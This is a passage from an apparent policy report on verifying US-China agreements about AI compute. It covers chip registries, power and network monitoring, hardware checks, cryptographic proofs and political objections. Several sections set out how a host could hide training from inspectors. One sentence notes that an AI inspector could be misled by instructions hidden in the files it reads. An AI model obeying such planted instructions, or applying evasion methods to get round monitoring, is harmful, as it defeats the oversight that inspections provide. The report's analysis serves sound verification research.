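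The trend over time is harder to explain by technology alone. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements have no oversight at all. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Weapons did not suddenly become impossible to inspect in 2000. They use "independent" loosely, since their examples include the INF Treaty, whose two parties inspected each other. Wan and colleagues think the American-Soviet treaties scored so highly because each side had equal reason and equal power to demand strict checks from the other.

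### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that for AI these problems would make each other worse. The argument uses an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. The monitors would want to know about chips and how their owners use them. From this they could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or which sites do military work. The trouble would then build up in four steps:

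1. The host fears exposure and restricts the data it provides.
2. The restrictions leave doubts about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the host's fear of exposure.

Progress in AI could speed this up. Software that finds an undeclared training run might also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, including some the monitor collected years earlier. More efficient training methods could let a developer stay below the threshold and still build the kind of model the agreement was meant to catch. Opponents could then fairly say that the old standard was no longer adequate. Daley expects some of their demands to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

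Each step has happened in some earlier negotiation, but Daley does not show that the steps would reinforce each other as strongly as the argument suggests. Negotiators have also escaped similar traps, for centrifuges and for missiles at Votkinsk, by finding measurements that let inspectors check what they needed to while revealing less about everything else.

Daley's main proposal is a general design rule called filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the host should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The yes-or-no radiation test in centrifuge plants meets the first requirement well. Daley admits that nobody yet knows whether a system for monitoring advanced AI could do the same against a determined state. Such a system also could not limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

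Daley also wants both sides to jointly test possible ways of cheating before their negotiating positions harden, so that new demands for access have to be based on evidence. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing similar work for the nuclear test ban. AI changes too quickly for a process that long, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing that governments or unofficial groups could begin separately.

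If a country thought that a small lead in AI could become permanent, it would have reason to refuse even an inspection that revealed only its upcoming training runs, because advance warning of them would give away part of that lead.

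## What AI compute inspectors would need to see

How much a host would have to reveal about its AI compute depends on the rule that inspectors are checking. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, was concerned with arms control for military AI. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the chips behind large training runs, and they tend to assume one or more of these rules:

| Rule | Question for inspectors | Evidence they need |
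|---|---|---|
| Account for all advanced chips | Are the chips where the host says they are? | Factory and sales records, chip counts |
| Declare large training runs | Is any large run missing from the list? | Chip counts, and records of how the chips spent their time |
| Cap the size of training runs | Did any run exceed the limit? | Total operations in each run, including runs split between sites |
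| Test models before wide release | Is the model in use the one that passed? | Matching weights and code, and the test results |

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a host's declarations are true and checking that they are complete, and few methods do both well.

Some governments have already written compute thresholds into their rules. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. Both relied on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check those figures.

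A threshold for training is also an imperfect measure of what an AI system can do. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run.

### One training run in 29 days

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips, their top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve in practice:

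*time = total operations ÷ (chips × top speed × utilisation)*

Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, and each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. Together they complete 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months.

The larger cluster could finish 12 such runs in a year. By counting the chips, inspectors could therefore learn that a laboratory was able to break a limit of 10^26, but not whether it did. A single run uses about 8 per cent of what the cluster can do in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the chips' work to rule out a hidden one.

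The obvious way to do that is to read the usage logs. A log with one entry per chip per hour would have almost 70 million entries for the 29-day run. It would show inspectors when the run started, how often it stopped, how reliable the chips were and how much capacity was left for other projects. Inspectors could also compare several logs to work out how quickly the laboratory's runs were growing. Daley warns that an analyst could learn more by combining such records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications.

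Inspectors would learn far less from a yes-or-no answer about whether any run had passed 10^26 operations. But if they asked every week, they would know in which week a run crossed that threshold. If they could also change the threshold each time, seven answers could narrow a run's size to less than 1 per cent of the original range. An agreement would therefore need to fix both the question and how often inspectors may ask it.

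### Finding and counting the chips

A chip registry lists each advanced chip with its owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few factories make the chips, while secret data centres may be hard to find, partly because new training methods let several data centres work together as one. Inspectors could record chips as they left the factory, or check a state's declaration of the chips it already had, and then make sure none disappeared.

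A complete registry would prove how much computing a country could do, but it would also give a rival a map of that capacity, including any military sites on the list. Much of the data for a registry already exists in cloud companies' billing records, which show the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips were connected. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they leave out chips that a company or government runs for itself, and nobody combines the records of different companies.

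Chips could also report where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. This might reveal only a general location, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) explores the mathematics of a stricter version, in which an owner could prove that a chip was in an American data centre without revealing which one.

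Satellites and electricity records can help find large sites. If each chip and its cooling used one kilowatt, 100,000 chips would need 100 megawatts around the clock. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat. These methods are ready for use, and rivals can already collect most of what they reveal through national technical means. But a data centre that trains AI models may look much like one that runs climate simulations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI research needs relatively few chips, so satellites would be much less useful for verifying a ban on small experiments than a ban on large runs.

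Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a host agreed to let them into its data centres. A count confirms the registry but doesn't show what the chips do, and while counting, inspectors may see how the host connects, cools and guards them. Managed access should work fairly well for counting, because an inspector can count servers without seeing what is on a screen. Someone would still have to open a sample of the servers to check that the right chips were inside.

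The number of sites could be a bigger problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a cheat might split a run between clusters of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Twenty such clusters would match the laboratory in the example. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes routine visits to the largest sites, with further inspections when a state requests them or when monitoring detects something unusual. Inspections triggered by monitoring would start automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

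### Reading the power cable

The current a chip draws depends partly on what it is doing. Training alternates between processing data and updating the model, while inference, in which a finished model responds to requests, involves no updates. A sensor on the power cable can distinguish the two without access to the software, and its readings are harder to falsify than the chip's own.

In April 2026 Ansari could find no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. Gargiulo and Kulp have since begun to fill that gap in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They recorded 930 five-second samples from a single Nvidia H200 chip running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI program. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. They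 then disguised training in four ways. For three of these disguises, a toughened version of the software caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training without having seen that disguise before.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the same type of chip doing its declared work and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching the software to recognise training. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among that work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

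That result comes from one chip running a small model. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. They would also have to trust their original recording. When it left out some of the declared work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, which everyone would notice. But if the host secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

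Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy needed for one operation could vary by a factor of two, even in the same number format. A host could therefore do its declared work with less energy than inspectors assume it needs, and use the difference for other work.

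In one test, the team hid work equal to 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. Their theoretical upper limit was 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. With several extra checks and assumptions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. But this requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors have no practical way to measure yet.

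If the 5.9 per cent figure applied to the whole cluster in the example, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim, the host could hide about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in a year, nearly twice the limit. Power sensors therefore look more promising for showing what kind of work a chip is doing than for checking, on their own, whether the host has kept to the limit.

Sensors may also reveal too much. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which observers worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic field. A host would want any sensor to process its readings on site and pass on only the result, much as the scanner at Votkinsk examined only thin slices of each missile canister.

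### Tapping the network

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world without letting inspectors read the traffic. Their device would convert the data into hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data and that nobody can practically turn back into the original.

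The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the host kept the data. Later the inspectors could pick hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the host keeps its data private but cannot change it afterwards. If a host had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

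The host also needs to know that inspectors are not using the tap to steal information. Cankaya and colleagues would put a glass splitter in the inspectors' line, so that the host received an exact copy of everything the inspectors received. The tap would also rewrite the parts of each message that either side could use to smuggle out information.

These taps are meant to stop a host from getting the results of secret training out of the building unnoticed. They would not prevent the training itself, and they would do nothing about an undeclared second data centre. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

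A cruder method restricts the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the large volume of updates the groups would have to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not to see any code. In return for this privacy, the host would give up using those chips for large training runs, including permitted ones.

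### Repeating some of the work

Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating a random sample of the work on other computers. If the results match, they can work out how many hours the declared work needed and whether the chips had enough time left for a forbidden run.

Inspectors can detect cheating by checking a small sample of records. Suppose the laboratory in the example disguised a 10^26 run as ordinary work, so that about 8 per cent of its records for the year were false. If a check always exposed a false record, 37 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The odds are far better than under the biological weapons protocol because inspectors would be sampling from a set that included the false records. If the laboratory used unregistered chips instead, the checks would find nothing.

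An honest laboratory might fail a check that involves repeating its work, because computers round off numbers as they calculate and the result can depend slightly on the order in which they add them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. To use the method, the host has to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed at once. The demonstration covered inference, so the method still needs testing on large training runs.

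This method needs the most sensitive material of all the methods. The computers that repeat the work must have the model weights, and they may also need the training data and code. A laboratory would be reckless to hand these to an inspector. The method is therefore only as safe as the facility where the checking happens, and rival states have not yet built one that they both trust.

### Checks built into the chip

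Chips could record their own work. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory use and network traffic, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence if the host is dishonest, because the host can access them through the chip's basic software.

Ansari describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each checking that the owner has a valid licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. The other puts the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This design is easier to protect, but if the second processor fails or someone breaks into it, the whole system fails.

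In principle, these chips could prove more about their own use than any other method. Baker and colleagues say the chips offer the greatest transparency, so a badly designed version could also expose the most information. They are also among the least mature methods. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work started now, enough would be in use between 2032 and the end of 2034.

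Each side would also have to trust whoever made the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published in June 2026, describes a sabotage technique that changes the chemistry of tiny parts of a chip without altering its layout. The change would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. The draft advises researchers to stop trying to build an advanced chip that two rival states could both trust.

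### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can reveal what sensors in declared data centres cannot, such as the existence of an undeclared data centre. Western governments confronted Moscow about its secret biological weapons programme only after Pasechnik defected. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that governments routinely gave asylum to people with sensitive knowledge during the Cold War.

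Nobody can predict how reliably inspectors could learn of violations from staff. Baker and colleagues think it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A large training run needs many engineers, which makes exposure more likely, but a government could choose them carefully and threaten them. An engineer who could report a secret run would probably also know the laboratory's best methods, so Baker and colleagues favour private reporting channels with a narrow scope. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors.

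These methods could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect hosts will be able to get around the technical ones, including sensors, taps and secure chips, until researchers have made substantial progress. They propose using several methods together, so that a host would have to defeat all of them to cheat.

### Checking data that inspectors cannot read

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The June 2026 working draft has one of the more detailed plans for doing this. It would put a secure room inside the host's own data centre, so that confidential data never left the site. A check would work like this:

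1. Network taps send hashes of the data centre's traffic to the inspectors.
2. The inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The host sends the matching data into the room.
4. At least three separate sets of computers repeat the work and check it against the rules. The host trusts one set, the inspectors another and a third party the last.
5. If all the computers agree, the room releases a short verdict, and the host sees everything the inspectors receive.

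Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea, a device called an information barrier that measures a warhead's radiation and shows them only whether it passes or fails. But researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics for this that both sides could trust, and they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft tries to avoid this problem by giving each side its own computers and comparing the results. Both sides would then need to trust only simple parts they can inspect, such as glass splitters and one-way cables.

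This is a sensible way around the trust problem, but it would still be demanding for the host. Inspectors would have to monitor who entered the data centre, check the cabling and watch for hidden radio signals, so the plan protects the data partly by giving outsiders more access to the building. The host would also have to store its traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

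Small leaks would also remain possible. A malicious computer in the room could deliberately give a wrong answer, and the resulting disagreement would send a signal to someone outside. Each such fault could leak only one bit of information, equivalent to a single yes or no. The draft proposes a limit on the number of faults allowed before an investigation begins. Investigators would then have to tell sabotage from an ordinary malfunction, but the draft doesn't specify how.

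Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually let a host convince inspectors that it did a calculation correctly without showing them the private data it used. But standard versions for AI reveal the model's general design, such as the number of layers, and a proof about one calculation does not show that the chips did nothing else.

The main obstacle is how much computation the proofs require. The draft cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same chip could do the original calculation in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took almost 2,000 times as long. If training had the same overhead, the laboratory in the example would need about 150 years to prove its whole 29-day run on the same chips.

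Nobody has to prove a whole training run if random samples are enough, and the proof techniques are getting faster. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs can work even for the largest models, although they acknowledge that other recent assessments considered this impractical. Researchers also have to make the proofs reproduce the rounding errors of real AI chips.

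Most of these plans also need tamper protection, such as seals or enclosures that show if someone has opened them. Ansari argues that the aim should be to make tampering visible, as the IAEA does, since no enclosure will stop a determined state forever. The working draft would add guards, cameras and random inspections rather than rely on seals alone.

### What prototypes have tested

Researchers have built some of the parts. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that uses confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. The system ran a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 and recorded every disclosure of data in a log shared by three other machines. But it was built for companies that handle users' data, and it depends on chip makers' security features, which a rival government might not trust.

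*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses an AI system as the inspector. The AI reads private files inside a protected part of a computer and can answer questions only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so 1,000 questions could reveal at most 2,000 bits, about 250 characters of plain text. That is far too little to copy a model, but enough to describe a secret project if the inspectors choose their questions well. The host might also try to mislead the AI with instructions hidden in the files.

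Daley mentions recent work that measured how much information six narrow verification tasks leaked and found ways to reduce it. This is the right kind of test because it measures collateral information instead of relying on the host to trust the inspectors. But Daley cautions that reducing leakage in six separate tasks does not show that a whole inspection system could do so.

The protection also depends on who receives the findings. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the international inspectorate would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered, including registries, monitoring data and inspection results. Each government could then check the evidence for itself, but would also receive whatever the inspectors had learned about the other.

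## The old objections applied to AI compute

No treaty requires inspections of AI compute, so no government has yet had to accept or refuse them. But similar objections have already come up in smaller disputes, mostly over American efforts to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. These disputes are weaker evidence than a refusal like Britain's in 1933 or Mahley's in 2001. A company that fights a tracking rule is mainly protecting its sales and does not have to plan for war. The American rules also bind only one side, so they cannot show what a government would accept if its rival had to accept the same terms.

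Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said publicly on what terms it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China's closest statements are about American chips. In July 2026, when Congress moved to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That complaint was about trade and doesn't show how China would respond to an inspection agreement that bound both countries.

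### The fight over chip tracking

In May 2025 eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act. It would require companies such as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to build location verification into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One supporter, the Democrat and former particle physicist Bill Foster, also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster told Reuters, and independent experts agreed, that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products.

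That spring, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In August the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in switch for disabling chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The post accepts monitoring software if customers know about it and agree to it.

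In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

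The company's later conduct supports him. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool shows where each chip is and provides records for audits by the US Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Three days later, Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

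Nvidia changed its position under heavy pressure from Congress, which suggests that feasibility was never the main obstacle. Its case against remote shut-off has held up better. Fleet Intelligence is software that customers know about, so it roughly matches what the company said in 2025 it could accept, although customers who must agree to get chips have little real choice.

### Training methods and customer data

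An inspector at a chemical plant might learn how the owner makes a product. In a data centre, an inspector might see an AI laboratory's training methods and model weights, as well as data belonging to the cloud company's customers, which may include hospitals, banks or ministries. Even if the owner agrees to expose its own secrets, those customers may never have agreed to expose their data.

Cloud companies will reveal information about their customers when they want something in return. Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates them any chips, according to a report by The Information cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Drug companies similarly admit foreign inspectors when they want to sell medicine abroad. Neoclouds can therefore share customer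 lists with some outsiders, but here the recipient is a supplier, not a rival government.

Software can answer part of the objection. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect a program, then run it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. The demonstration used confidential computing, which Harack considers good enough for commercial models. He warns against relying on current versions if the United States or China were trying hard to break them. The method therefore protects a laboratory better against competitors than against a foreign intelligence service.

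Inspectors could also remember secrets and take them to a new employer. Leklem and Maheshwari report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A company could hire an inspector who had just spent two years in its competitors' data centres. The inspectorate could make its staff wait before joining the industry, but it would have to pay them enough to accept that.

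The objection that inspections expose trade secrets is weaker for counting chips and checking their location than it was for biotechnology, because inspectors need not see any code or data. It is stronger for checks that repeat a laboratory's work using its model weights, because someone who steals the weights gets the finished product.

### Exposure of a lead, a lag or a bottleneck

Britain in 1933 feared that inspectors would discover how little it had. A country that is behind in AI could have the same fear, and a country that is ahead could fear showing its rival how much the rival must do to catch up. Daley also points out that monitors might learn where a country's bottlenecks are. If inspectors found thousands of idle chips waiting for memory or electrical equipment, the other side would know which exports to restrict.

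A chip registry would be a particular problem for China because some of its advanced chips were smuggled in, as Huang now accepts. A March 2026 letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office cites a report in which an American official said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the export ban. A complete declaration would have to list such chips, and American investigators might use the serial numbers to trace the people who supplied them. If China left these chips out, it would be violating the agreement from the first day.

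China would have a strong reason to refuse a chip registry, even if it had no intention of breaking the limits on training, because the registry could expose smuggled chips and lead to prosecutions. Negotiators could solve this by letting each side declare the chips it already has without explaining how it got them, and by promising not to use the list to prosecute anyone. Many in Congress would see that amnesty as a reward for smuggling.

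The United States has a different reason to hesitate if it expects a lead in AI to be permanent, since even early warning of its training runs would help its rival. Daley thinks such warning could still appeal to both sides if neither expects a lasting lead and each would rather avoid an emergency race to catch up. No government has publicly raised this objection, but a government could not easily do so without saying how far ahead or behind it thought it was.

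Outsiders can already see a good deal, including power stations, construction sites and the accounts of listed companies. Inspectors could also delay their reports by, for example, six months to reveal less about current plans, but the training run in the earlier example takes 29 days, so the warning would come long after it had ended. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for centrifuge plants, where inspectors could check the uranium without learning much about a country's overall strength.

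### Data centres as targets and monitors as a way in

Iran fears that inspectors will find uranium whose location its enemies do not know. Large data centres are much harder to hide, so a list of them would give an enemy few new targets. Inspectors could still learn which sites do military work and how their cooling and backup power are arranged. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Governments could also promise not to attack the listed data centres, as India and Pakistan have done for nuclear sites.

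The monitoring equipment itself is a greater worry. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips, which Washington had recently allowed it to sell to China again, contained a backdoor (a hidden means of access). PC Gamer reports that Nvidia denied it. The regulator does not appear to have published evidence of a backdoor, and it had other reasons to pressure an American company. But it could easily have been worried about the chips too, since Foster had said two months earlier that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from working.

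The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text explicitly rules out requiring backdoors and kill switches. That is a fair answer for this bill, but Foster plans to introduce a stricter one in 2027. Under that bill, an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to prove that it had one before it could connect. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that later American laws would include the same assurance.

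The scanner at Votkinsk could examine a missile but could not disable it. A device with access to the chips in a data centre might be able to stop thousands of them at once, perhaps during a war, or copy what they were processing. That makes this objection stronger than earlier ones. The best reply is to separate checking from enforcement. Sensors on the power cable and one-way taps on the network can report what the chips are doing but cannot send them commands. Inspectors do not need a kill switch to tell whether a host has broken the rules, and a treaty could forbid one.

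### Efficient training, dispersed chips and copied weights

Critics can also argue that a determined cheat would get past inspection. Location checks show why an imperfect tool may still be useful. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, put the checks' accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in Shanghai, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait. Cotton concedes in his letter that "no tool is foolproof".

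More efficient training methods are harder to answer. Suppose that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, and that chips stay the same. A model that took 100,000 chips 29 days to train would soon need far fewer:

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25,000 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6,250 |
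| 6 | 1.6 × 10^24 | about 1,600 |

A fixed limit of 10^26 operations would miss this model after the first year. The parties could lower the limit every year, but then inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. A fixed limit would still catch developers who combined the new methods with the largest possible run, as companies competing for the best model tend to do. It would therefore delay the most advanced models for longer than it would prevent a cheat from developing older abilities.

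Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, admits that his proposals would be "much less motivated" if large efficiency gains or widely dispersed training became possible. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume both, and still conclude that states could verify rules for data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. For AI in weapons, they expect even five years of work to bring only limited verification. Their conclusion about data centres depends on installing monitoring equipment in small sites as well as large ones, so their answer to the futility objection requires a much larger inspection system.

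A connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes. Inspectors who find a secret training run after it has finished may therefore be unable to establish how many copies exist. Daley says detection at that stage provides information but no warning. Random visits as frequent as those to centrifuge plants could easily miss a run that lasts 29 days, so monitoring has to be continuous, with visits to support it.

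The futility objection is weaker for now than it was for biological weapons, because a secret frontier training run still needs thousands of scarce chips, while a dangerous pathogen can be grown in a single room. But the objection may get stronger each year. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies dominating chip manufacturing, and that this concentration may end about when the best monitoring technology is ready.

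### False accusation

False alarms would trigger some AI inspections. A broken cable might stop a chip from reporting its location, or a sensor might misclassify a weather simulation as AI training. A large data centre would produce such alarms constantly, and a rival could publish the worst-looking one.

China's questions about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chips show how hard such a charge is to refute. Nvidia could deny it but not prove the denial, and there was no agreed laboratory where a customer could send a chip for testing. The United States was in much the same position when Russia accused it of making biological weapons in Ukraine, since neither dispute had an investigator whom both sides trusted.

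An honest data centre operator can keep a locked record of its work and repeat the disputed part, whereas a vaccine maker can't regrow last year's bacteria to show that they were for a vaccine. If inspectors and hosts agree on how to repeat a computation, they should be able to settle many false alarms in days. The objection is therefore weaker for declared data centres, but an owner accused of having a secret data centre somewhere else would be no better off than the companies Mahley worried about.

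### Unequal burden

Current chip rules invite the complaint that West Germany and Japan made about the NPT, that its controls applied to some countries and not others. Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. The Chip Security Act would track exported chips, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A separate American rule issued in November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

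Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an Illinois computer company with customers in Malaysia, who worried that such rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He objected to delay and suspicion rather than to being watched, and said his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped those customers get chips.

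Under the biological weapons protocol, the countries with the most vaccine plants would have received the most visits, even though nobody suspected them. An AI agreement between the United States and China would direct inspections more closely to the risk. Belfield expects only five to ten large companies to matter for frontier training, and at many steps in chipmaking only one to three companies exist. Inspectors would spend most of their time with those companies, but whoever has the most chips also has the greatest ability to break a limit on training.

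The objection is therefore weaker against an agreement with equal rules than it was in 2001. It remains strong against the present American system, under which foreign companies are asked to accept tracking that their American competitors do not face. Other governments are unlikely to see that system as a first step towards shared inspection.

### Demands for chips in return

In 2001 Iran and others wanted the biological weapons protocol to loosen export controls, and since 2025 Iran has tied access for nuclear inspectors to an end to sanctions. China could similarly ask for advanced chips in return for admitting inspectors. There is no public record of such an offer, but chip controls are already an issue in US-China relations. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over the controls when he and Xi met in September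 2026.

Belfield sees a trade of this kind as an incentive rather than an obstacle. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries whose AI rules had passed international inspection could import the most advanced chips. This resembles the NPT's bargain, which promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. The agreement would give hosts a reason to keep inspectors, and it could be worth a great deal to countries that cannot make such chips.

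A buyer keeps the chips if the deal fails, whereas sanctions can be restored. A government could accept inspectors for two years while it builds up its data centres, then send them home. The seller could reduce this risk by delivering chips in small batches and limiting how long it supplies spare parts and software updates. It could also suspend sales as one of several escalating penalties, as Daley recommends.

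Congress may soon block the offer. One of the three bills bound for the defence package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed it. If it becomes law, an American negotiator would have much less to trade. This demand is as serious for AI as it was for biology, and perhaps more so, because the exports are the equipment inspectors would check.

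### Search law, secrecy and staff

Most American data centres belong to private companies, so inspectors would face the constitutional limit on unreasonable searches that led to the warrant rule for chemical inspections. The Chip Security Act avoids much of this problem because it concerns chips abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version that would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, sensibly objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a smuggler who knew the date could return the missing chips in time for the audit.

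A treaty could use the same approach at home by requiring companies to agree to inspection when they buy large numbers of chips, so that inspectors would need warrants less often. Congress would still have to pass the law, and it could let the president veto inspections, as it did for chemical inspections. China has legal barriers too. Its 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The Chinese government could remove this obstacle by approving access for inspectors.

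If an agreement requires tests of AI models, the side that runs the tests may want to keep the questions secret. Harack notes that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, and that a test of biological weapons knowledge may contain dangerous information. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but not to hide how long a test takes, who sees the results or how a company can appeal. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a rival's tests if those rules were secret.

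Companies' secrecy rules could also hinder inspections that rely on interviews. An engineer who is unsure which facts are confidential may say nothing, and a company that wants to hide something can make the rules vague. An inspection agreement would need to list what staff may tell inspectors and protect those who tell them. The legal objection is about as strong as it was for chemical plants, because in both cases governments can change their own laws.

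### Testing before negotiation

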